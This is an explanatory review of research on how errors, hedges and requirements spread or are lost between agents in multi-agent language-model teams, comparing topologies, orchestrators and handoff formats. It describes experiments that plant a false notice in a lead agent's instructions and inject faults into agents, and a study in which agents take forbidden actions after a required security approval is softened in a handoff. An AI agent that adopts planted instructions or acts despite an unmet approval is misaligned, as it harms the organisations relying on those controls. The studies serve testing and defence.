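The average number of agents an error spreads to in the first round is also a poor guide to later rounds if agents differ in what they know. In an experiment with six copies of the language model Grok-4.3, each copy had a private source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, while false reports from other agents carried a reliability of 0.80. The copies always followed the higher number. When all six were connected, the false claim spread to 1.67 other agents on average in the first round, well above 1, and then stopped because every agent with a weaker source had already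 adopted it and the rest had better evidence.

Niu and colleagues also show that adding links raises the growth factor only if each link carries as much communication as before. If a sender splits a fixed amount of communication among more recipients, the threshold for similar agents stays the same.

### An error that almost every agent adopted

Xie and colleagues also tested meaningful errors in six frameworks. In the main test, they put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source that had moved in the instructions of the first agent to act. The teams had three or four agents, including reviewers. In five of the six frameworks (MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL), every agent had adopted the notice by the end. In the sixth, LangChain, average coverage was 89.2%. The error moved through the chains one step at a time, while in the meshes it reached every agent within three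 steps.

In a star, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it began. Errors that began at the hub reached 100% of agents in both LangGraph and CrewAI, while those that began at a worker, on the edge of the star, reached 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. One affected agent in a team of four is 25%, so most workers' errors apparently never spread beyond the worker. A worker's error can reach the other workers only if the hub adopts it first, so the hub filters every agent's errors except its own.

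The researchers also corrected the error at different steps. A correction at step 2 came after an average of 1.0 rounds of wrong content, one at step 4 after 2.9, and one at step 6 after 3.9. They describe this as growing resistance to correction. But the measure counts the wrong content that built up before the correction, not the work needed to undo it, so it would tend to rise even if late corrections were easy. A team with more work based on an error probably has more to redo, but these figures don't measure how much more.

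The near-total spread depended heavily on the notice being in the first agent's standing instructions. Developers train language models to follow such instructions, and the agent had no reason to suspect this one. When Xie and colleagues instead inserted a plain false claim as an ordinary message, it reached the final output in few runs or none for most combinations of framework and task. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did so in 46.7% of runs. More persuasive versions of the claim reached the final output in at least 76.7% of runs in every framework except CrewAI.

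The tests also measure different things, since one counts agents and the other final outputs. Still, they suggest that the same kind of team can pass on nearly everything in its instructions but reject most of what arrives in a message. An outdated line in a prompt may therefore be more dangerous than a stray false statement from one agent.

### Tracking claims to stop the spread

Xie and colleagues built a defence that acts on messages without changing the connections between agents. A program splits each message into single claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that follow from the confirmed ones. If a claim contradicts them, the program sends the message back to its author for rewriting, along with the evidence. The fastest mode forwards the remaining, uncertain claims with a warning label. A balanced mode checks those from influential agents,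 such as the ones that combine others' results, and a strict mode checks them all. The program also records where each claim came from.

The false claim stayed out of the final output in an average of 89% of runs in the fastest mode, 93% in the balanced mode and 94% in the strict mode. These averages cover three frameworks and both plain and persuasive claims. Results varied widely between combinations, and the worst was 58.3%, for the fastest mode in LangGraph. When agents simply reviewed their own messages before sending them, the average was 32%.

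The protection used about 21,000 tokens in its fastest mode and about 58,000 in its strict mode for each usable output free of the false claim, compared with 13,000 for self-review. The checks also relied on a knowledge base that the researchers built themselves. A team without such a source would have less to check its claims against.

Detecting a false claim did almost nothing unless the program also blocked it or sent it back. In a test with that step removed, the program still ran its checks but kept only 3.1% of runs clean, compared with 2.2% with no defence at all.

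The defence also lowered the estimated transmission rate, β. In LangGraph, the fastest mode cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and final coverage from 80% to 18%. The error was still above the threshold for growth, because the estimated δ was 0 and any transmission exceeds that. But it grew by only about 12% per round, and the run ended before it had spread far. For a short task, how fast an error grows can matter more than whether it is above or below the threshold.

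### A chain in which errors shrank

*Hallucination Cascade* found that errors shrank instead. Jamshidi and colleagues ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics ranging from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent produced a new version of the answer. The score for unsupported content fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last in the three-agent chains, and from 0.413 to 0.345 in the two-agent chains.

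The researchers also matched claims in each answer with claims in the next. They classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened, 21.3% as preserved errors and 7.3% as amplified errors. Another 11.4% disappeared. An agent can lower its score for unsupported content by omitting claims, some of which may be true. Such omissions may explain why factual accuracy also fell in the three-agent chains, from 0.789 to 0.769.

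Part of the improvement probably comes from switching language models between agents. The published averages match exactly if GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA had the lowest, and therefore best, score of the three, so scores would improve from the first agent to the last even if no agent corrected another.

A separate comparison of different agent orders gives a rough check on the headline result. GPT-5.3 averaged about 0.418 when it went first. When it went last in a three-agent chain, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, depending on the order of the other two. That is an improvement of about a fifth for the same model, compared with more than a third in the headline result. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in either position. Some of the damping therefore seems real, but the headline figure overstates it.

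The paper's design also includes chains with deliberately inserted errors and chains of five and seven agents, but it reports no separate results for any of them. It therefore shows what happened to errors the language models made themselves, but not whether an inserted error would have died out.

### Why one study found growth and the other damping

Xie and colleagues count the agents that adopt one claim, while Jamshidi and colleagues score whole answers, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Kim and colleagues use a third measure to report 17.2-fold amplification. The study designs also differ in ways that could change what happens to an error.

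One factor is what later agents can check. In *Hallucination Cascade*, every agent saw the original request and all earlier answers, and the topics were ones covered in language models' training. An agent that received a false statement about photosynthesis could answer the question afresh and notice the difference. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, the moved data source was invented, so nothing in an agent's training could contradict it.

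Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested a chain whose agents had much less to check against. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, and an analyst, a writer and a reviewer then worked in turn, each seeing only the previous agent's output. Singh and Pawar changed 346 figures after the first stage, shifting most amounts by 15% to 40%. With no checks between stages, 60.7% of the wrong figures were still in the final report. The rate was 92.2% after the analyst and 65.9% after the writer, so most of the losses came when the writer turned the analysis into a short narrative. Some figures may have been dropped for lack of space rather than because an agent detected an error. The count also relies on matching numbers, so it would miss a wrong figure that had been reworded as a phrase like "dominant supplier".

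Whether an error grows may also depend on the kind of task. An agent improving an answer can replace any sentence in it. In a software team, the engineer builds on the architect's design, and later work builds on both the design and the code. Rejecting an early assumption later then means redoing other agents' work. This difference fits the results, but neither study gave the same team both kinds of task, so its effect has not been isolated.

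Errors can grow even when every agent sees the original question. In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) ran networks of six agents for five rounds, giving each agent the question and its neighbours' latest answers. Without a defence, unsupported content grew by a factor of 1.34, and each adopter led to an estimated 1.08 new adoptions, just above the threshold. In networks with a few highly connected agents, the figures were 1.45 and 1.21. Jamshidi was also the lead author of *Hallucination Cascade*, which found the opposite. A likely reason for the difference is that an agent in a network can get its own error back from its neighbours and take it as confirmation, which can't happen in a one-way chain. But the studies also used different questions and mixes of language models, so the loops may not be the only cause.

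Of the factors that affect whether an error grows, where it starts has the best experimental support. Yu and colleagues kept the team and task the same and changed only where a factual error entered. When they put it in the input that the agents shared, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the language model. In one case, a mesh of Qwen2.5-14B agents fell from 38% to 8%. When they gave the error to one agent, accuracy fell by only about 2 to 4 points. Most of the loss from the shared error need not have come from spread between agents, because each agent that used the shared input got the error directly. The loss of 2 to 4 points is the better measure of a cascade, and it suggests that in these teams an error that began with one agent usually did little harm to the final answer.

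## Does the way a team is connected decide how much damage an error does?

The most quoted evidence that a team's connections affect how much damage an error does comes from Kim and colleagues, who reported that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and that a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. Those numbers are easy to misread, because in the same study teams of independent agents failed only about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as a single agent.

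### The same topology can help one task and ruin another

The later version of the study covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a benchmark, a model and a way of organising agents. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the main experiments ran from Gemini 2.0 Flash to GPT-5. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- three independent workers
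- a star, with an orchestrator and three workers
- a mesh of three agents that debate for three rounds
- a hybrid, which is a star whose workers can also message each other.

All of them had the same tools and task prompts. The researchers also matched total tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, so that a team couldn't do better simply by reasoning more.

Four of the six benchmarks have between 50 and 100 tasks each. The other two, on fixing software and using a command line, have only 20 each, so a single task moves a success rate by five percentage points. These are the results for the four larger benchmarks, with each team's success shown relative to the single agent's:

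| Task | Single agent's success | Independent | Star | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% |

The hybrid gained 73.2% on financial analysis and lost 39.0% on planning, which made it the least bad team there.

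Kim and colleagues attribute the contrast to how easily each task can be divided among agents. One agent can study a company's revenue while another studies its costs and a third its competitors. In the planning task, every crafting step changes the inventory that the next step depends on, so agents can do little in parallel. Because the token budget is fixed, messages between agents also leave the team fewer tokens for reasoning than a single agent would have. Some of the loss on planning therefore doesn't come from errors spreading between agents, and we can't tell how much from the success rate.

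The result that held up best in the later version is that adding agents helps less and less once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. Newer models pass that threshold on more kinds of task, so the large gain on financial analysis may not carry over to them.

### What the 17.2 measures

The first version of the paper defined error amplification as a team's failure probability divided by a single agent's. But 17.2 can't be that ratio, because the single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks. Even a team that failed on every task would have a ratio of only 1 / 0.534 = 1.87.

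The later version separates two measures. The 17.2 is a "trace-level" figure, which estimates extra work from the tokens in execution traces. The task-level ratio, which compares how often tasks fail, is about 1.1 to 1.3 according to the paper. The published average success rates allow a rough check:

failure ratio = (1 − team's success rate) / (1 − single agent's success rate)

For independent agents, this gives (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18.

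| | Average success | Failure ratio | Trace-level figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Star | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The mesh has the second-highest trace-level figure, but it failed least often. Three of the recalculated ratios are also below the paper's range of 1.1 to 1.3. One possible reason is that this table's success rates are unchanged from the first version, which covered four benchmarks instead of six.

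These averages differ by only 0.2 across the four kinds of team, but the differences between tasks are much larger. The star's failure ratio was 0.57 on financial analysis and 1.66 on planning, so the same topology nearly halved failures on one task and raised them by two-thirds on the other.

The trace-level figure doesn't track total work either. Independent teams took 58% more turns than a single agent, the smallest increase of any team, and hybrid teams took 515% more.

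Much of the confusion probably comes from a January 2026 Google Research blog post, in which Kim and colleagues described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. The experiments didn't measure that rate, because they didn't track individual mistakes. Other researchers have since accepted the reported figures without questioning them. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites 17.2 and 4.4 alongside a theorem about how much more often a team fails than one agent. Under that theorem, the ratio for independent agents can't exceed the number of agents, which was three in the main experiments.

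Kim and colleagues also tested whether error amplification predicts performance. In the first version, it seemed to do more harm on tasks with many tools (*p* = 0.007). In the later version, it was not a significant predictor once the model included the other measures of coordination (*p* = 0.658), though its combination with the single agent's success rate still had some relation to performance (*p* = 0.030, after allowing for similarities between results from the same benchmark). But the first version's regression used error amplification values from 1.0 to 17.2, the same range as the averages in the table. This suggests that every team with the same topology received the same value. If so, the regression could hardly separate the effect of error amplification from the effects of other differences between topologies.

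The wording became more cautious too. The first version's abstract listed error amplification among three "dominant effects" and attributed the 17.2 figure to "unchecked propagation". The later version's conclusion describes error amplification as a directional, trace-level pattern. With two more benchmarks, the statistical model also explained less of the variation in performance, 37% rather than 51%.

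### Which errors does an orchestrator catch?

The better evidence for central checking comes from the errors, which Kim and colleagues sorted into four types. A logical contradiction is a claim that conflicts with another claim or with the agent's own premises. Numerical drift is a result more than 5% off because of accumulated rounding or unit mistakes. Omitted context means an agent fails to use something already established. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicting assignments, can occur only in teams.

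| Error type | Baseline | Independent | Star | Mesh | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical contradiction | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 9.1% | 11.5% | not given |
| Numerical drift | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Omitted context | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 8.3% | 11.2% | not given |
| Coordination failure | none | 0% | 1.8% | 3.2% | 12.4% |

For the first three types, the independent teams' rates fall within the baseline range, so there is no sign of a 17-fold increase. The star did best on omitted context, where the paper reports a 66.8% reduction. That figure compares the star with roughly the top of the baseline range. Compared with the bottom, the reduction is 47%.

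Numerical drift, which includes the misread unit in the company report, fell least. An orchestrator can detect when two workers report different revenue figures, but it has nothing to compare if only one of them read the accounts. In the hybrid teams, numerical drift was higher than the baseline, which Kim and colleagues attribute to rounding errors that spread between agents.

The proposed mechanism is verification. In a star, the orchestrator compares the workers' reasoning before combining their results, and in a mesh the agents challenge one another. Teams with one of these checks made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent on average, and 31.4% fewer on financial analysis, where figures are easy to compare. Teams of agents working independently made 4.6% more factual errors than a single agent.

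This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly, which would require a star whose orchestrator combines results without checking them. An orchestrator also sees all the workers' results, which might reduce omissions even if it never looks for mistakes. Despite fewer factual errors, the star's average task success was almost the same as the single agent's.

Kim and colleagues later ran three newer models on the web research tasks. With GPT-5.2, independent agents again did worse than a single agent, scoring 35% compared with 45%. They did slightly better than a single agent with Gemini 3.0 Pro (40% compared with 36%) and Gemini 3.0 Flash (36% compared with 34%). On 100 tasks, differences of two to four points could easily be chance, but they don't support the idea that independent agents always multiply errors. With each of the three models, either a star or a mesh scored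 highest.

### What happens when one agent is faulty

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tests how much damage an error does by deliberately putting errors into six existing systems, two for each of three structures. In the linear systems, messages went one way, for example from an analyst to a coder to a tester. In the flat systems, agents talked back and forth as equals. The hierarchical systems were the closest to a star because they had a higher-level agent, such as a judge who listened to two debaters and then decided.

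The researchers made one agent faulty at a time, without telling the others. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it would make mistakes that were hard to spot, or intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences of every message. The tasks were programming, arithmetic puzzles, translation and judging texts, and the agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

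Performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical systems, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both methods. The size of the hierarchical systems' advantage is less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives larger drops for them, 12.1% and 9.2% under the two methods.

It is also unclear how much of the difference comes from the structure. There were only two systems of each kind, so the difference could reflect their prompts or the number of agents, which ranged from two to five. The advantage may also come as much from having a spare answer as from having a judge. In the debating system, two agents answer the same question, so the judge still has a good answer if one debater is faulty, and Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to this. In a chain with one coder, the tester has no second program to fall back on.

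Results from adding checks to a chain also suggest that a chain is fragile mainly when its agents accept whatever they receive. On programming tasks, one of the linear systems scored 76.2 without a fault, 43.3 when the coder had faulty instructions and 40.9 when its messages contained inserted errors. When Huang and colleagues told every agent that it could challenge what it received, the scores rose to 70.7 and 72.0, recovering more than four-fifths of the loss without adding any agents. Also adding an inspector that read and corrected every message raised the scores to 75.0 and 73.8.

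The type of task mattered about as much as the team's structure. Faults lowered performance by 22.6% in programming, 9.9% in arithmetic, 5.4% in judging texts and 4.7% in translation. One wrong line may stop a program from working, while a translation with one clumsy sentence can still score well.

Some inserted errors improved the result. In one case, the researchers added a mistake to a Fibonacci program that already had one. A second agent noticed the new mistake and asked for a correction, and the rewrite fixed both. Obvious errors can prompt a review, and the systems generally coped better with syntax errors than with code that ran but did the wrong thing.

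These experiments are old, and no one seems to have repeated the full comparison on 2026 models. *Smarter Saboteurs, Better Fixers* (2026), a later study of linear teams, found that GPT-3.5 had often written the faulty instructions inconsistently. One set asked for subtle errors in working code but suggested wrong indentation, which stops a Python program from running. Some instructions told the agent it was "vicious", which led open-source models to refuse the task.

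### A hub that checks everyone can also mislead everyone

In the hierarchical systems that Huang and colleagues tested, the faulty agent was always a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic above it. Their main result therefore shows only how well a hub protects a team from errors by its workers. In the tests by Xie and colleagues described earlier, an error that began at the hub reached every agent, while most errors that began at a worker stayed there.

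A small calculation shows when a hub is worth having. Suppose that three workers each make a serious error on 5% of tasks, independently of one another, and that one such error spoils the result. By the serial formula given earlier, the result is right 0.95³ = 85.7% of the time without a hub. If a hub catches half of the errors, the workers' part is right 0.975³ = 92.7% of the time. If the hub spoils a share *h* of tasks by its own mistakes, the whole team is right with probability

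(1 − *h*) × 0.927

This is better than 85.7% if *h* is below about 7.5%. With ten workers, there are more errors to catch, so the hub could spoil almost 23% of tasks and still be worth having. But a hub that approves everything only adds its own errors.

Huang and colleagues found that a code comment stating that a bug had been fixed could lead agents in all six systems to accept code that was still wrong. A hub can also judge work by the wrong standard. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) compared topologies using the MAST failure labels and found that stars had a characteristic verification problem, in which the hub's criterion for a good result drifted away from what its workers were doing.

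Two experiments give some idea of how much the hub's quality matters. Huang and colleagues tested one flat and one linear system. Programming scores fell to 25.3 and 22.0 when the agents handing out tasks were faulty, compared with 29.3 and 26.8 when the agents doing the work were faulty. Faulty instructions did more damage, but only by four or five points. One reason is that an agent told to follow instructions seldom questions them.

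Kim and colleagues put a weaker model in different positions of a star, on the web research tasks:

| Model family | All strong | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong orchestrator, weak workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34% | 21% | 19% |
| Anthropic | 43% | 42% | 37% |
| Google | 37% | 23% | 18% |

In all three families, weak workers reduced success slightly more than a weak orchestrator did. That makes sense for this task, since the workers do the searching and even an excellent orchestrator can't use a page that nobody found. In meshes, mixing strong and weak models changed success by at most six points in either direction. A weak model makes more mistakes of its own but, unlike a faulty one, doesn't push one particular false claim, so these results don't contradict those of Xie and colleagues.

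### More links carry both errors and corrections

The best topology also depends on what goes wrong. When messages are lost instead of wrong, the hierarchical advantage disappears, and Zhou and colleagues found that flat teams kept far more of their success than hierarchical or linear ones. *ResMAS* (2026) found that resilience to random agent failures rose with the number of agents and links. For wrong answers, Niu and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which moderately sparse networks suppressed errors while still passing on useful information. These findings are compatible because an extra link gives both correct and false messages another route to their recipient.

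*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) argues that the pattern of interaction matters more than the size or alignment of the models. It reports that larger models agreed almost completely and corrected almost no errors, while smaller ones stayed more independent. If that holds generally, using better models throughout would not make up for a bad topology.

Other evidence suggests that connections matter less than what each agent is told to do. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* took teams that software had optimised for one kind of question and replaced either their roles or their connections with ones optimised for another kind. Replacing the connections lowered accuracy by an average of 1.24 percentage points, while replacing the roles lowered it by 13.00. Connections mattered more on one of the six question sets, which required combining facts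 from several long documents. Replacing them lowered accuracy by 5.36 points on that set, compared with an average of 0.4 on the other five. The study didn't insert any errors, so these results show how much connections matter to ordinary performance, not how far a fault spreads.

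## What is lost when a message passes through several models?

Agents in any topology work from messages that are usually far shorter than the work behind them. A search agent may read forty pages and send on two paragraphs. It has to be selective because the next model can take in only a limited amount of text, and every extra word adds delay and expense. The recipient gets the conclusion, but often not the evidence for it or the reasons to doubt it.

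Suppose that the search stage of a company-report pipeline writes: "Exports may have risen by 8%, according to one unaudited source." The next agent's summary can go wrong in three ways:

- Omission: the summary doesn't mention exports.
- Distortion: it gives a different fact, such as a rise of 18%.
- Loss of qualifiers: it keeps the fact but drops the words that limited it, as in "Exports rose by 8%."

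Qualifiers can disappear a few at a time. Suppose a single unaudited source says that a company's exports rose by 8%. One agent shortens this to "Exports reportedly rose by 8%", which no longer shows that there was only one source or that nobody had audited it. The next agent drops "reportedly", and a third recommends the company because of its "rising exports". Each edit looks like ordinary tidying, and the 8% never changes, so a check that compares numbers would find nothing wrong. A later agent can't work out what is missing either, because "Exports rose by 8%" is also how an agent would summarise audited accounts.

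A message can lose a qualifier as small as one character when it passes between models. In *Playing telephone with generative models*, Elavsky and Bearfield (2025) used a chart with one bar labelled ">19", because its source gave only a lower bound. They asked a model to describe the chart, then asked a fresh copy to redraw it from the description alone. With both ChatGPT and Claude, the "greater than" sign disappeared, and ChatGPT also changed 19 to 19.1. This was a small demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such losses happen.

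### A hundred retellings of one news article

Psychologists have passed stories along chains of people since at least the 1930s to see which parts survive. Perez and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They looked for attractors, which are stable forms that different texts drift towards as models retell them.

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) ran much longer chains, using Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each copy of the model received only the previous copy's message and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. The chains started with an invented 195-word news article about a city renovating its libraries. They marked 26 items in the article, such as names, dates, quotes and hedges, and ran 100 chains of 100 retellings.

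By the end, the article had shrunk to about 50 words and kept only 9 of the 26 items. Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, after which the text barely changed. The city's name survived in every chain, and the name of its council in half of them. Dates survived 35% of the time and the result of the council's vote 30%. Percentages, quotes and hedges did worse, with half-lives of one to three retellings. About half of the hedged language was gone after a single retelling. An ordinary pipeline has three or four stages, so these early losses matter more to it than what happens by the hundredth retelling.

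Ghafouri and Ferrara conclude that tentative claims arrive without their qualifications, but their first experiment only partly supports this. It tracked just two hedges, and one of them, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", is barely a hedge. The claims it tracked also had a half-life of one retelling, so in many chains the claim probably disappeared along with its hedge, which would be an omission rather than false certainty.

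They also tested whether a model could recover the missing content at the end by asking it to present the final message to a human reader. The number of surviving items only rose from 8.7 to 8.8. The model had the last message but not the article, so it would have had to guess the result of the vote.

A second experiment tested certainty. Ten short texts gave the same facts about artificial sweeteners, in tones ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. Their assertiveness scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, and after 100 retellings they had all converged on about 4.4. The tentative texts became more confident, as in the export example, but the overconfident ones became more cautious. Retelling therefore makes tone nearly useless for telling a guess from an established result.

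How much of an argument survives also depends on the other arguments in the message. When one text contained several arguments about a policy, 25% of the content of the stronger ones survived, compared with 14% for the weaker ones. When each argument was sent alone, strength made little difference. A valid but minor reservation may therefore be most likely to get lost when it appears alongside a strong main point.

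Human readers didn't reliably notice what was missing. In several surveys of about 200 people each, participants read either an original text or its retold version. Those who read the retold library article answered 42% of factual questions correctly, compared with 81% for those who read the original, and they rated the retold article less informative. But readers of the sweetener texts found the retold versions more credible and their level of confidence more appropriate, whether the original had been tentative or certain.

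### A better instruction prevents much of the loss

Asking a model to share "the important parts" of a message means asking it to leave something out. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) instead told each model to pass on the complete message. The messages were short work briefs containing twelve facts, such as who owned a task, when it was due and what nobody was allowed to do. Zeng compared five formats, from free prose to JSON, a standard way of writing data in named fields.

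DeepSeek-V4-Flash preserved at least 97.3% of the facts through six handoffs in every format. It preserved all of them when instructed to write in prose, include every fact, and copy names and numbers exactly. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, kept only 61% to 82%, depending on the format. When it used JSON, it lost a fifth of the facts in the first conversion but only about five percentage points more over the next five handoffs. It lost almost 22 points over those five handoffs when it wrote free prose.

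Text can therefore pass between models without heavy loss. But none of the twelve facts was a hedge such as "may have risen", so the experiment doesn't show whether hedges survive as well as deadlines. Faithful copying also preserves mistakes. When Zeng replaced a task owner's name with a wrong one halfway along chains of the smaller model, the wrong name was still there three handoffs later in 83% to 100% of chains.

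### When a requirement becomes advice

Some qualifiers limit what an agent may do, not just what it should believe. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that needs approval from a security review before it can send out a document. A reviewing agent correctly reports that the approval is missing. The handoff message still mentions this but calls the approval a formality, and the next agent acknowledges that it is missing but requests to send the document anyway.

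The researchers ran 1,296 such cases, and the reviewer had identified the obstacle in all of them. When the handoff copied the requirement unchanged, no agent took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the unresolved approval for the next agent to deal with, 60.8% of agents took one. Compressing the message over several simulated steps weakened the requirement in 97.2% of cases, and 31.9% ended in a forbidden action.

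These rates depend on the rules of the test. The acting agents had instructions to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop because of caveats, so a requirement that had turned into a caveat was unlikely to be followed. Some conditions also deliberately added deadlines or reassuring language. The experiment shows how much damage a change of wording can do under these rules, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in companies.

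Sun and colleagues then took 64 handoffs and added four explicit fields: that the action was blocked, what was missing, who could supply it, and what to do in the meantime. The next agent recognised the obstacle in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The field stating that the action was blocked mattered most. Without it, the next agent recognised the obstacle in only 40.6% of runs, although forbidden actions still fell to 7.0%.

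### What a short note leaves out

In the cases so far, the lost content was in the original message. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) studied knowledge that agents had to work out for themselves before they could pass it on.

Liu built 56 small text games, called worlds, with hidden rules. In one, an agent sees two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps show how to set the dials, but nothing on the screen explains this. Each attempt, or life, scores from 0 to 5. The starting position changes every time, so knowing the rules helps in the next life but memorising a series of moves doesn't. Each world's rules fit into a note of 300 characters. Six models each averaged at least 4.61 when given a note written by the designer.

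Liu then compared two ways of learning without the designer's note. In one, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. The share of learning that the relay failed to pass on is

(*M* − *R*) / (*M* − *S*)

where *M* is the single agent's average score in lives five to eight, *R* is the relay's score in the same lives, and *S* is the score of an agent that knows nothing. For GPT-6 Astra, this is (4.57 − 4.12) / (4.57 − 2.21) = 19%. For GPT-5.6 Luna it is 48%, and the other four models fall in between. For most of the models, the eighth agent in the relay did about as well as the single agent had in its fourth life.

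The relay differs from the single agent in three ways: the agent changes, someone compresses the history into a note, and each new note builds on the previous one. Liu separated these effects by adding two intermediate set-ups. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol in the ten worlds where its loss was largest:

| Set-up | What the player receives | What the note's writer can read | Average score |
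|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary relay | 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Relay with a better-informed writer | 300-character note | Every life so far | 3.47 |
| Relay without notes | Full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
| Single agent | Its own history | No note | 4.24 |

Each row changes one thing from the row above, so the differences between rows add up to the total loss of 2.59. Repeated compression accounts for 1.82 of this, or 70%, and a single compression for 0.82. Changing the agent made almost no difference (−0.05). For GPT-6 Astra, letting the writer read the whole record recovered 82% of the loss in its ten worst worlds. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, it recovered only 40%, and compressing once did about as much damage as compressing repeatedly.

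The 70% and 82% are probably somewhat too high, because choosing the worlds with the largest losses also tends to select unlucky relay runs. New runs in those worlds would score better even if the notes were no better. Across all 56 worlds, where there is no such selection, the better-informed writer recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points that GPT-6.1 Sol had lost, or 61%.

Liu's explanation is that some rules become clear only after several lives. An agent sees a lamp change, doesn't know why, and leaves it out of the note. The next agent sees something that would have explained the change but doesn't know the lamp changed. The notes fit this account. In the two strongest models' relays, a correct statement in one note survived into the next almost 90% of the time, but a correct statement missing from one note appeared in the next only about 15% of the time.

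More detailed instructions didn't solve the problem. When Liu asked GPT-6.1 Sol to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open, it averaged 1.57, slightly worse than with the plain request. Allowing 1,500 characters raised the score to 3.83, probably because a longer note has room for observations that nobody can explain yet. Liu recommends storing the full record and writing every summary from it. The same advice applies to a single agent that repeatedly condenses its own history, since it also summarises summaries.

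### How a doubtful decision becomes a premise

An agent may also be unsure of a decision without passing on that uncertainty. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that this results from how agents connect. A search tool needs one query and a database field needs one value, so an agent must choose one even when it is undecided.

In their example, an agent chooses among three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. It sends the first query both times, so the next component can't tell a clear choice from a near-tie. Shi and colleagues measure the difference with entropy, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely:

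*H* = −∑ *p* ln *p*

The first case has an entropy of 0.23 and the second 1.10, almost the maximum for three options. Once the agent has sent the query, only one choice is visible, with an entropy of zero.

Shi and colleagues argue that a tidy format makes an output look reliable. A complete database field seems to have been checked, and a fluent answer seems well reasoned. The next agent uses the output as a premise, other conclusions build on it, and no one returns to the original doubt. The researchers call this confidence laundering.

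Information is certainly lost in their example, but how much that matters depends on the case. If three queries are about equally likely because they are equally good, losing the near-tie does no harm. An agent can also be consistently wrong, with no uncertainty to pass on. The extraction stage that misread thousands as millions might well have done so every time.

As a remedy, the paper proposes passing on part of the model's internal state, the numbers it computes before producing each word. The researchers tested whether these numbers reveal uncertainty, using a small Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters that answered questions using web search. They had it answer each question 20 times and treated widely scattered answers as a sign of uncertainty. A separate program identified the uncertain cases better from the internal state than from the answer alone, or from the answer plus a confidence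 score or a written explanation of the doubts.

This supports the claim that wording and scores omit some information. But the test measured how well a program detected uncertainty, not whether a second agent made better decisions as a result. The remedy may require access to a model's internals and a recipient that can use them, which would rule out many commercial models and teams that combine different models. Shi and colleagues acknowledge these limits and add that people can't easily inspect such signals.

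### Simpler ways to pass on doubt

The most obvious alternative is to state confidence as a number. The 2026 survey *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* describes debates in which agents report their confidence and remaining doubts before the final judgement. Such a number helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that answers given 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, trained agents to produce calibrated confidence scores and to use the scores they received. The agents, based on Qwen3-8B, answered questions that required facts from several documents. A trained two-agent chain answered 47.5% of questions correctly without confidence scores and 59.0% with them. Agents that received a low score tended to search again. When the first agent instead wrote its confidence in its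 text, in words or figures, accuracy was only 50.0%, even after training.

A poorly calibrated score can be worse than none. In teams where two agents reported to a third, removing the part of the training that calibrated the scores lowered accuracy to 51.8%, compared with 54.8% for a team that exchanged no scores. Fan and colleagues also tested whether the gain in the chain came from the score itself. Replacing the score with a random number lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 49.3%. Hiding the score lowered it to 50.0%, although an agent trained to expect a score might do worse without one even if the score were uninformative.

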